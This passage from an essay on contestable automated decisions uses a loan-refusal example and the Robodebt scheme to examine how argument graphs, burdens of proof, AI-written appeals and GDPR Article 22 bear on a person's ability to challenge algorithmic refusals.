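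One dataset was used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which could help a lender check what an applicant can afford. The graph for this data showed income as a cause of age and sex. The researchers, standing in for experts, cut those links. This made the model more sensible but no more accurate, as its score stayed at 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original network had scored 0.76, but the improvement came from an earlier step that automatically removed weak links.

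The program guarantees only that the network will not use the direct links experts have cut, and indirect effects may remain. Russo and Toni designed the method for technical experts and say that a person refused credit would often need a simpler explanation. Our applicant would probably need an expert's help to contest the bank's network this way.

### People who were not heard

Every global change alters decisions about people who took no part in the dispute, and some of them may be worse off. Suppose the bank has added the training argument to its general graph, then discovers that one applicant forged a certificate and lowers the argument's base score from 0.7 to 0.2 for everyone. The next applicant with a genuine certificate has a claim strength of 0.48 and is refused because of a dispute they knew nothing about. Where places are limited, as in hiring, even a change that favours one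 group takes a place from somebody else.

The bank can find many of these effects in advance by running the proposed change on past applications and listing the verdicts that would flip. If the change edits base scores, this takes only simple arithmetic. If it edits the description of a fact, as in the tumour test, a language model has to extract that fact again from every file. Unlike the method of De Angelis and colleagues, this check can allow some verdicts to flip. Some would be earlier refusals over training breaks, which the bank ought to reconsider anyway.

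One reply to the objection about unheard people is to separate the authority to decide a case from the authority to change the rule. A loan officer could accept the certificate and grant this loan at once. A credit committee would then decide whether the general graph needs a training argument, after identifying who else it would affect and asking for their views. Akhtar and Freeman propose a similar arrangement for equipment records, where a reviewed decision becomes a precedent only through a separate, recorded step. A reviewer could later withdraw the precedent, and the system would flag the decisions that had relied on it.

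Separation protects other people from a hasty change, but it also keeps the old rule in force until the committee acts, which would be hard to defend if the rule were unlawful. In the meantime, the bank could send cases that resemble the successful challenge to a loan officer instead of refusing them automatically. The officer would ask each applicant why the break happened.

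## Who decides whether a challenge counts and how much it weighs?

Someone must decide whether an applicant's argument enters the argument graph and what base score it gets, just as a loan officer who asks about a career break must decide what to do with the answer. If applicants score their own arguments, they can always win. Giving the training argument a score of 1 raises the loan claim to 0.8, even if the training never happened. If the bank or its model sets the scores, the bank is judging a challenge to its own decision. It could admit the training argument, score it at 0.2 and refuse the loan again, because a rebuttal needs a score above 0.25 to succeed.

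Leofante and colleagues expect challengers to offer grounds and the contested system to assess them. At the bank, the software that refused the loan would then also decide whether the certificate justified changing its decision.

### Users, models and preset scores

ArgLLM-App lets its users set the arguments' scores. This is harmless when someone wants to know whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, since they gain nothing by manipulating the scores. But a loan applicant could manipulate them to get a loan.

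If a language model scores the arguments, the applicant cannot set the scores, but the bank still chooses the model, and the wording of an argument may affect its score. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how much wording affects AI decisions on complaints about US financial companies. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers who differed in age, location, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about whether to award money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. Average differences between social groups were at most half a percentage point.

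All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts, such as an added bank error with a documented loss, than to changes in style. This helps an honest applicant with a certificate, but the systems received only text, so an invented error would presumably have worked just as well. Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For one model, this removed most of the gaps linked to education and social status but did not make individual decisions more stable. The study tested whole decisions, so the effect of wording on a single base score could be larger or smaller.

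The preset score of 0.85 that Akhtar and Freeman describe for reviewers' arguments does not depend on how an argument is worded. In the loan graph, a training argument with this score would raise the claim to 0.74 under DF-QuAD. If the bank gave every applicant's argument the same preset, anyone who got a rebuttal of the employment argument into the graph would get the loan, so the whole dispute would be about which arguments to admit. If the bank's replies also started at 0.85, one reply would lower the claim to 0.45 and an answer from the applicant would raise it to 0.70. Whoever argued last would win, as in Dung's framework. The preset makes more sense for the data stewards it was designed for, who are employees with no obvious stake in how the company labels a sensor.

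### Repeating an argument

An applicant can succeed by repeating a point, even with a strict assessor. Suppose the applicant has no certificate and instead adds "my salary arrives every month" and "my earnings are regular" to the existing argument that income covers the repayments. The assessor gives each new argument only 0.3. Combined support still rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.804, just above the attack of 0.8. The claim reaches 0.502 and the bank lends, although it has learned almost nothing new.

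Lower scores only mean that the applicant needs more copies:

| Score of each extra supporter | Number needed under DF-QuAD | Number needed under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 21 |

Repetition can also work against the applicant. Suppose the certificate has reduced the employment argument to 0.24 and raised the claim to 0.68. The bank's language model then adds another attack on the claim, "there are several months without payslips", with a score of 0.8. This restates the employment argument, but the training argument attacks only the original. The combined attack rises to 0.848 and the claim falls to 0.376, lower than before the applicant submitted the certificate. The applicant would have to notice the copy and rebut it too.

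One remedy is to merge arguments that share a source, but whoever decides which arguments to merge can then decide the case. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that two of their arguments for sensor drift come from the same claim record, one based on a fault code and the other on the sensor's replacement. Under their scoring rule, leaving out the weaker of the two would cut the margin for sensor drift from 0.907 to about zero. The loose linkage, at 0.839, would then have led before the steward changed anything.

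A shared source is also an imperfect test of whether two arguments repeat each other. The same record can contain two different facts, such as a fault code and a replaced part, while letters from two people may repeat a single rumour. Akhtar and Freeman suggest testing whether a decision stays the same when someone draws the graph differently. The bank could compute each verdict twice, once with similar arguments merged and once with them separate, and send the case to a person if the results differ.

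The bank could also require evidence for every argument. Under the scoring rubric that Akhtar and Freeman propose, an assessor would first check that the cited source applies to the case, and would give the argument no score if it didn't. This would exclude a certificate for a course the applicant took five years before the break, but it would not stop someone from citing the same payslip for several slightly different claims.

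A limit on the number of arguments would stop that, but it could also keep people with several good points from making them all. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) models a dispute as a game in which each player must restore their preferred result at every turn. In one example, a player has the arguments to win but loses because the rules allow only one per turn. An applicant who had to rebut objections about both a career break and an alleged default would have the same problem.

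### Argument schemes as an admission test

Argument schemes offer a more principled way to decide what enters the graph. As *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* explains, a scheme is a template with premises, a conclusion and a set of critical questions that point to ways of attacking the argument. A scheme for the training argument might look like this:

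- **Major premise:** Time off for training that an employer asked for counts as employment.
- **Minor premise:** This applicant's break was training that the employer asked for.
- **Conclusion:** The break is no reason to refuse the loan.
- **Critical questions:** Did the employer ask for the training or merely allow it? Does the certificate cover the whole break? Can the bank confirm who issued it?

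The bank could admit any argument that fits a scheme and comes with some evidence for its minor premise. If a critical question had no good answer, the bank could record that as an attack on the argument. For example, an undated certificate would not show that the training covered the break. The bank could also use schemes to spot repetition, because two arguments with the same scheme and the same minor premise make the same point. ArgEval can use schemes to guide a language model as it writes arguments, but using them to screen challenges from the public would be a further step.

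The questions in this kind of scheme test the minor premises, so they suit disputes about an applicant's circumstances better than disputes about the bank's policy. Someone who objects to any use of employment history might find no template for that objection. If the bank wrote the schemes, it would also decide which objections it had to consider.

### Who loses if the evidence is balanced

Suppose the applicant's argument is admitted, but the employer denies having asked for any training, and the bank has no reason to believe one over the other. The claim then stays undecided under grounded semantics.

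Courts have to decide cases even when doubt remains, and do so by giving one side the burden of proof. *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) distinguishes two such burdens. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence for a claim, while one with the burden of persuasion must make a convincing case for it and loses if the matter remains in doubt.

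In one example, a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's cancer, and it is unclear whether the doctor ordered all the tests that the medical guidelines required. Without a burden of persuasion, the model leaves both the doctor's diligence and liability undecided. If the doctor has to prove diligence, as under Italian law, the model rejects the argument for diligence, so the doctor is liable. In another example, a woman shot an intruder who may have been threatening her. The prosecution must prove murder, so doubt about whether she acted in self-defence is enough to acquit her.

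The model produces these results by changing two rules. Normally, it rejects an argument only if an accepted argument defeats it, but it also rejects an argument with the burden of persuasion if an undecided argument defeats it. And if two equally strong arguments contradict each other, the one with the burden loses. Applied to the loan, these rules give four possible results:

| Burden of persuasion | Training argument | Employment argument | Loan |
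|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The applicant must show that the employer asked for the training | Rejected | Accepted | Refused |
| The bank must show that the employer did not ask for it | Accepted | Rejected | Granted |
| The bank must show that the break counts against the applicant | Undecided | Rejected | Granted |

The evidence is the same in every row. Who bears the burden also affects what goes on record. If the bank has to show that the break counts against the applicant, it grants the loan without finding that the training took place. That could matter when the applicant later asks for a credit card. The model in Calegari and Sartor's *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) can either leave such underlying facts undecided or go on to accept those that fit the result.

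According to Calegari and colleagues, the law considers which party can more easily provide evidence and whether a weaker party needs protection. The applicant has the certificate, while the bank has more power and can contact the employer. It would therefore be reasonable for the applicant to produce the certificate and for the bank then to have to show that the certificate is wrong. Criminal law divides the burdens over self-defence in this way. Australia's robo-debt letters instead made people disprove their debts.

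Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor apply the burden of persuasion to frameworks like Dung's, in which arguments have no inner structure. A QBAF usually produces a number even when the evidence is balanced, so the burden is easy to overlook. The claim's base score and the cut-off partly determine who bears it. The loan claim starts at 0.5 and must end above 0.5, so an exact tie between support and attack means a refusal, which implicitly places the burden on the applicant.

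### Lying and withholding arguments

Some people will try to win with arguments they do not believe. In *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, Kontarinis and Toni (2015) looked for signs of this in how people debate. They define lying as adding an attack or support one does not believe in, and hiding as withholding a sincere contribution that would change the result.

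They predicted that liars would be more active and more one-sided than average, and that their contributions would fit less well with any known group of opinions. They expected hiders to be less active but also one-sided. They checked these predictions in 100,000 simulated debates of 12 participants each. When the test flagged someone as lying more than average, it was right 69 per cent of the time, but it missed 59 per cent of such liars. Only 52 per cent of its flags for hiding were right.

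A third of the simulated participants lied more than average, but if only 5 per cent of loan applicants were liars and the test's error rates stayed the same, about four in five flags would be wrong. One-sidedness is also a poor warning sign in an appeal, since people contesting a refusal naturally argue for the loan. Kontarinis and Toni describe their results as preliminary and say the flags are warnings about potentially malicious users, not definite identifications.

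*Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019) describes a different test, which compares what someone announces with what an observer believes they really think. A bank rarely knows an applicant well enough to apply this test and would do better to check the certificate. But checking takes time. Denzinger, who has studied malicious argumentation with Kuipers, warns against automatically rejecting whatever a system cannot check in time, because this also excludes valid arguments.

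The bank can hide arguments too. It might know about the applicant's savings and leave them out of the graph, or hold back a second reason for refusal until the applicant has answered the first. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* treats keeping one's arguments private as a strategic advantage. Requiring the bank to disclose all its reasons at the start would remove much of this advantage.

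Computational complexity does little to prevent such tactics. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, 2013) shows that a winning move can be hard to compute when the players do not know each other's arguments. But that result concerns the hardest large cases, and the loan graph has only a handful of arguments.

### Appeals written with AI

Writing a challenge used to take enough effort to discourage many people, including some with good cases. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, an AI agent can write and submit a council tax appeal for about 12p. Rewording an argument 14 times costs hardly more.

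*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. There was no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. The collection cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some increases began before ChatGPT.

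US federal courts have seen a similar change. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of civil cases filed by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 per cent after it. In two large categories of cases, the study used writing style to identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. These complaints contained more citations but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. People who use AI may have weaker cases to begin with, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made their complaints worse.

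Judges heard those cases. A language model that scores arguments might be more likely than a judge to give a weak argument a high score. ACAL's rubric, for instance, gives credit for authoritative citations, and AI-written complaints are often full of citations. Such a rubric would need a check that the citations exist and support the argument.

Institutions' responses include advice to the public and limits on how people can submit. The Irish Data Protection Commission has advised people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). Another Irish body, which hears appeals over access to environmental information, stopped accepting them by email. Its web form limits the number of words, and each appeal costs €50. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email*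 (2026) quotes internal messages in which staff worried that long appeals made it easy to miss the point. Staff also worried about access for people less comfortable with technology, and one doubted that the form would help, since people could paste AI text into it.

Fees and similar obstacles are quick to introduce, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Limiting the number of submissions does little to reduce their length. In a quarter of the cases, governments had introduced AI tools themselves. For a contested decision, this could mean that one model scores a submission written by another.

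mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) suggests reducing demand by letting one person's case help others. At the bank, adding the training argument to the general graph would spare later applicants an appeal. An argument graph could also help with long submissions if the appeal form asked for one ground at a time, with its evidence, and showed which of the bank's reasons it answered.

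### An independent adjudicator

Since each side has an interest in the scores, there is a good case for letting someone with no stake in the result decide which challenges count and how much they weigh. Akhtar and Freeman propose part of this: one model would write the arguments and another would score them. The independent checks they recommend would test the scoring method, but the applicant also needs someone to rule on this certificate. A separate appeals unit or an outside ombudsman could do so. EU law already gives the applicant a right to human intervention, but an employee who answers to the lending department would hardly be independent.

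The adjudicator could apply the two thresholds that Huang and Grote distinguish. The lower threshold would decide whether a challenge is admitted, and the applicant would need only a relevant new point and some evidence to meet it. The adjudicator would then score the argument without seeing the claim's current strength, because someone who knows that any score above 0.25 will secure the loan may decide the outcome first and pick a score to match. The adjudicator should also score the bank's arguments, because the 0.8 for the employment argument is as open to dispute as any number the applicant proposes.

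In a case this small, the arithmetic adds little for an adjudicator who has read the certificate and phoned the employer. Its main use would be to show which disagreements between adjudicators affect the decision. Under DF-QuAD, the bank lends whether they score the training argument at 0.4 or 0.7, so that disagreement doesn't change the outcome. A smaller one can, because the bank refuses the loan at 0.2 and grants it at 0.3. A bank with many similar cases could also compare the scores that different adjudicators give to similar certificates to find out whether some are consistently harsher.

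Adjudicators are expensive, especially if AI keeps increasing the number of appeals. The graph could help to save their time by showing which disagreements don't affect the decision. For example, if the bank gives the training argument a weight of 0.3 and the applicant gives it 0.9, the claim's final strength is 0.52 or 0.76. The bank should lend in either case, so an adjudicator doesn't need to decide the weight.

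## Where does recomputing a verdict fall short of contesting a decision?

An adjudicator who has scored the training certificate can settle whether this applicant should get the loan. But other challenges concern whether the bank had the right to automate the decision, or what it owes to people it wrongly refused. The table compares the legal requirements and design needs from earlier sections with the operations on an argument graph. It covers graphs that make the decision, not graphs that only explain another model's decision. Contestation and redress each have several rows because the match depends on what the person objects to and what would put it right.

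| Requirement | Operation that would meet it | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is in use | None | Absent |
| A usable explanation and justification | Show the arguments, their sources and their effect on the claim | Partial |
| Correction of a wrong fact | Attack or remove the argument that rests on it | Full |
| A hearing for missing context | Add a rebuttal | Full |
| A challenge to how much a fact counts | Change a base score or edge weight | Partial |
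| A challenge to legal power or purpose | None | Absent |
| A challenge to discrimination | None within a single graph | Absent |
| A request for discretion or mercy | None | Absent |
| Review by a person who can change the decision | None | Absent |
| An organisation that answers for the decision | None, though a log can show who made each edit | Absent |
| Outside scrutiny of secrets | Give the regulator or court the full graph | Partial |
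| Sound methods | Prove which way a challenge moves the claim, and test the verdicts | Partial |
| A timely response | Recompute at once | Partial |
| A channel for challenges | Provide a form that turns an objection into an argument | Partial |
| Help and representation | Prompt the person for missing evidence | Partial |
| A reasoned reply | None | Absent |
| A new decision | Recompute the verdict | Full |
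| Suspension, repayment or compensation | None | Absent |

Several of the partial matches depend on work outside the graph. For example, DF-QuAD can recompute the loan verdict instantly, but the bank still needs time to check the certificate. Similarly, people can use a web form to add arguments only if they know it exists.

### Facts, context and weights

Suppose the applicant never took a career break, and the bank has confused them with someone of the same name. Removing the employment argument raises the claim from 0.4 to 0.8, so the bank lends. Freiesleben and colleagues list such mix-ups among the errors that get into lenders' data, along with outdated job details and duplicate credit entries.

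When a record is wrong, recomputing the verdict fully matches contesting the decision, but argumentation adds little, because a bank with an ordinary credit model could also correct the record and run the model again. Leofante and colleagues similarly set aside challenges to inputs as trivial because such challenges require no change to the model. An argument graph is more useful for finding the error than for correcting it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that the GDPR's right to correct personal data does not oblige a decision-maker to identify the records that most influenced a decision. A person might have to check tens of thousands of entries, whereas a graph could point to the one behind the employment argument. The bank must also correct its database, or the same error could return in its next decision.

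Argumentation helps most when the applicant has context to add. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between misjudging what the recorded data warrant and misjudging the person. The refusal may have been reasonable given the dates alone, yet wrong about whether this applicant would repay. They rank new evidence that exposes an error about the person as the strongest ground for reversing a decision. Unlike a credit model with fixed inputs, an argument graph can be extended with such evidence as a rebuttal.

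An applicant who disputes a weight can change it and recompute the verdict, but may lack standing, the legal entitlement to bring a particular challenge. Lowering the employment argument's base score from 0.8 to 0.5 would secure the loan. The bank could reply that 0.8 is its policy for everyone, and that applicants may correct facts but not set policy. Article 22 does not settle whether applicants can challenge the policy. In *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to have an appeal process and grounds on which people can appeal. This seems to leave the choice of grounds to the organisation.

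Freiesleben and colleagues accept the decision-maker's norms in all their grounds for contesting a decision. They acknowledge that someone might object to a cut-off because it allows too many wrong decisions, but they do not pursue such objections. A regulator would have a stronger claim than an applicant to dispute a policy. Leofante and colleagues suggest extending their model to cases in which a regulator contests a bank's system alongside a customer.

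The applicant may also be able to question a weight without claiming any authority over it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept conflicting models as grounds for contesting a decision, and base scores can conflict in the same way. For example, the bank's repayment records might support ten sets of scores equally well, with seven leading to a refusal and three to an approval. Whichever decision is correct, at least three of the ten sets are wrong about this applicant, so a set chosen at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to report such disagreement to the person concerned. The bank might still refuse the loan, but it could not present 0.8 as the only score its evidence supports.

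### Objections that the graph cannot represent

Under EU law, the bank may automate the decision only if one of three exceptions applies. Suppose none does. The applicant could enter "the bank had no right to automate this decision" as an attack on the employment argument, and if the attack were scored high enough, the loan would be approved. Approval would be the wrong result, because the bank's lack of legal power is no evidence that the applicant can repay. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell note that a person who contests a decision may want a different decision, or may want to nullify the existing one and return to the position they were in before it. Recomputing a strength and applying the cut-off can only produce another decision.

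An improper purpose is even harder to represent. A council might refuse a market trader's licence to punish the trader for criticising the mayor, and justify the refusal with three unpaid parking fines. Even if the fines are real and the graph's arithmetic is correct, the decision is flawed because officials looked for the fines and scored them so highly in order to punish the trader. The evidence of that motive would be in the officials' emails, or in their treatment of other traders with fines.

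Discrimination can also be invisible in a single case. Suppose 30 per cent of the women who apply to the bank have had a career break, compared with 10 per cent of the men, and the employment argument has a base score of 0.8 for every applicant. Every graph follows the same rule and none includes the applicant's sex, but women are three times as likely to have their employment argument attacked because of a career break.

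*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which surveys 168 legal cases from 19 jurisdictions, argues that a refused loan applicant needs to compare their treatment with that of similar applicants. It also proposes a right to test decisions with modified inputs, but in this example changing the applicant's recorded sex would not change the verdict, so that test alone would not reveal the problem. The applicant would need figures about many other people, which only the bank has. Dignum and colleagues would let people argue that the decision-maker treated a similar person better, but someone refused a loan rarely knows who was granted one.

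The graph can represent only part of a request for leniency. Hardship can be an argument, for instance that the applicant needs the loan to pay for a parent's care. But mercy means accepting that the reasons favour refusal and lending anyway. A loan officer could get this result from the graph only by giving some argument a score that nobody believes, which would falsify the record. The bank could instead create a general exception for hardship, but that would be a rule, and some people would fall just outside it. Huang and Grote observe that a person with the final say might use discretion to make up for problems in a model's recommendation, but a fixed semantics leaves no room for such discretion.

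### Reasons and remedies

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), following Bayamlioğlu, interprets the right to contest a decision as requiring both a way to challenge it and an adequate response. Suppose the bank scores the training argument at 0.2 and tells the applicant only that the claim now stands at 0.48 and the refusal remains. The applicant cannot tell why the certificate counted for so little.

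The bank could get almost exactly the same result by scoring the training argument at 0.7 and adding an attack on it, "the certificate is undated", with a score of 0.71. The applicant would then know what was wrong and could ask the employer for a dated copy. So a graph can contain a reasoned reply, but none of the operations requires the bank to give one, and lowering a score takes less effort. It would help to have a rule that anyone who lowers the score of a challenger's argument must add the reason to the graph.

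A new verdict may also come too late. If the applicant lost the deposit on a flat while the bank considered the certificate, raising the claim to 0.68 does not return the money. Suspending a decision matters most when it takes something away, as when an agency collects a disputed debt. Dignum and colleagues suggest attaching obligations and permissions to each possible outcome of their dialogue. A program could then record that the bank owes compensation, but someone would still have to decide the amount and make the bank pay.

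### Does Article 22 require a person to decide again?

Suppose the applicant types the training argument into the bank's website. A language model scores it at 0.2, DF-QuAD computes 0.48, and a second refusal arrives within seconds, without anyone at the bank taking part.

There is a good argument that the second refusal is also a solely automated decision. It affects the applicant in the same way as the first. The bank cannot dismiss the new strength as just a calculation, because under the SCHUFA judgment a score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Nor does the applicant's involvement count as the human intervention required by Article 22(3), which must be "on the part of the controller", here the bank. If automatic recomputation were the bank's only response, the applicant could contest the second refusal, receive a third from the same software and never reach a person.

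The contrary reading relies on the wording of Article 22(3), which lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision as separate items. On this reading, someone may contest a decision without asking for a person, and the bank may answer with another automated decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes four possible models, shown here with the loan:

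| The bank's response | Who makes the new decision | Do the Article 22(3) safeguards apply to it? |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer decides without using the system | A person | No |
| A loan officer considers the certificate and the system's verdict | A person, with the system's help | No |
| An employee checks the data and the processing, then the system decides again | The system | Yes |
| The system decides again without any employee | The system | Yes |

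If people must use the three safeguards together, the bank has to involve a person, which excludes the last model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell considered all four models compatible with the text. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed wording that clearly required a human assessment, but the final regulation omitted it. They thought treating the safeguards as separate might be most sensible, because people may want to give their view or speak to someone without challenging the decision.

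By contrast, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes Article 22 as a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision when someone challenges it. The EU guidelines on reviewers' authority, which the ICO quotes in warning against token gestures, concern the quality of human intervention and do not establish that every challenge must trigger it. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* decided that question. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the similar provision that preceded Article 22 was little used in practice, so there is little older case law.

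The applicant can demand human involvement under either reading, so the difference between the two affects the applicant's position less than it might seem, and automatic recomputation can be at most a first step.

It is also unclear when an employee's involvement stops the new decision from being solely automated. If the employee only checks that the upload worked, the system has decided again. But an employee who scores the training argument above or below 0.25 has in effect decided the case, even if DF-QuAD calculates the result. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for local government in London, treats human review both as a test of whether a decision is solely automated and as a safeguard. At the bank, one employee's assessment could both give the applicant the human intervention they asked for and remove Article 22's protection against the new decision.

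The bank could avoid much of this uncertainty by letting the program approve a loan after a challenge but never confirm a refusal. If the new argument did not raise the claim above the cut-off, the case would go to a loan officer. Someone would still have to check for forged certificates before the program approved anything.

### Payslips and the Robodebt scheme

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a person could win a case while the fault behind it remained. A royal commission (a public inquiry) reported on the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), if a person did not explain a gap between their declared income and their employer's figure, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

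A person might have earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and received benefits for the second half. Entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight, and this person correctly declared none while on benefits. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 for each, including the 13 without work, so the person appears to have been overpaid.

In an argument graph, the claim could be "this person owes a debt", with a base score of 0.3. The averaging argument ("average income was higher than declared income") supports it with a base score of 0.8. The agency demands repayment if the claim ends above 0.5. With these illustrative numbers, DF-QuAD gives the following results:

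| Situation | Averaging argument | Debt claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does not reply | 0.80 | 0.86 | Debt |
| Payslips rebut the averaging argument, score 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.36 | No debt |
| The person replies but has no payslips | 0.80 | 0.86 | Debt |
| Averages do not count as evidence of a debt, so the link is absent | 0.80 | 0.30 | No debt |

Adding payslips would therefore have cancelled this person's debt. The graph might also have helped people see that they needed payslips. The real debt notices did not explain the calculation, and people who confirmed their annual income online got no warning that the system would average it. Anyone who had been out of work for months could have spotted the mistake in the statement "you earned A$500 every fortnight".

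But the reviews went back up to five years, and the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. The agency left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of those whose cases had gone through the first online version had debts based on averaging.

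These people could not have made any edit that moved the burden of proof back to the government. A person without payslips had nothing to add, so the averaging argument succeeded by default. The system could also automatically add a 10 per cent penalty without evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

Payslips could not show that the method was unlawful either. They replaced the average with real figures only in the case of the person who supplied them. Some tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In those cases the agency obtained other evidence, as the tribunal directed, but it otherwise ignored the rulings. Ignoring them was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

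In 2019, the agency recalculated a debt to avoid a court ruling on its averaging method. Government lawyers had advised it that averaging could not establish the debt in the case, *Masterton*. The agency could defend averaging and let the court rule on its legality, or recalculate the debt as nil from other evidence and hope that the case would end. It chose to recalculate, so the challenger got a favourable new verdict but no ruling on averaging.

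A second case, *Amato*, ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income information could not establish a debt. After a class action began, the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In the graph, the declaration would remove the link between the averaging argument and the debt claim. A court had to make that change, and recalculating the verdict could not pay the refunds.

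The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several measures that editing a single argumentation graph could not achieve. It said that where government decisions are automated, people should have a clear path to review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The agency should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to. Officials should also identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and report them to senior staff.

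### How advocates of argumentation could reply

Advocates could point out that contestation can reach beyond one case. In the lending example by Leofante and colleagues, redress could mean rewriting the rule on continuous employment to allow for training or parental leave. With a general graph like ArgEval's, deleting the averaging link once would have changed every later Robodebt verdict, and the agency could have rerun old cases to find the people it owed money. To check for discrimination, an auditor could run the bank's general graph on thousands of past applications and compare the results for men and women.

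A general graph therefore goes much of the way from correcting one case to correcting many, but someone with authority has to be willing to change it. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the coded rules would stay in place until people changed them.

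Objections about legal power and procedure could have a separate graph, with "the refusal is valid" as its claim. Dung's framework would suit this graph because legal validity does not come in degrees. If the bank could not answer the attack "none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies", the validity claim would fail, and the bank would have to cancel the refusal whether the loan claim stood at 0.4 or 0.8. Dignum and colleagues already include objections based on norms and values, and they say that an institution's list of permitted arguments could also be contested.

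This second graph could represent a lack of legal power, a missing notice or an unfair hearing. It would help less with improper purpose, since the challenger would still need evidence from inside the organisation. The bank also should not judge whether its own decision was valid.

A human adjudicator who uses the graph would close more of these gaps. They could provide the human intervention that Article 22 requires and write a reasoned reply. They could also show mercy by openly departing from the computed verdict instead of altering a score. With the necessary legal powers, they could suspend a debt or order compensation. But their decision would no longer be solely automated, so a person who disagreed with it could not rely on Article 22(3) and would need some other appeal.

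An adjudicator also sees only the cases that people bring. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore recommends periodic reviews of recurring issues and public statements about how appeals have changed policy. For Robodebt, such a review could have checked how many other debts rested on the averaging that tribunal members had rejected. The paper also warns that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since the scheme better protect individual rights but do little about the structural sources of such harm.
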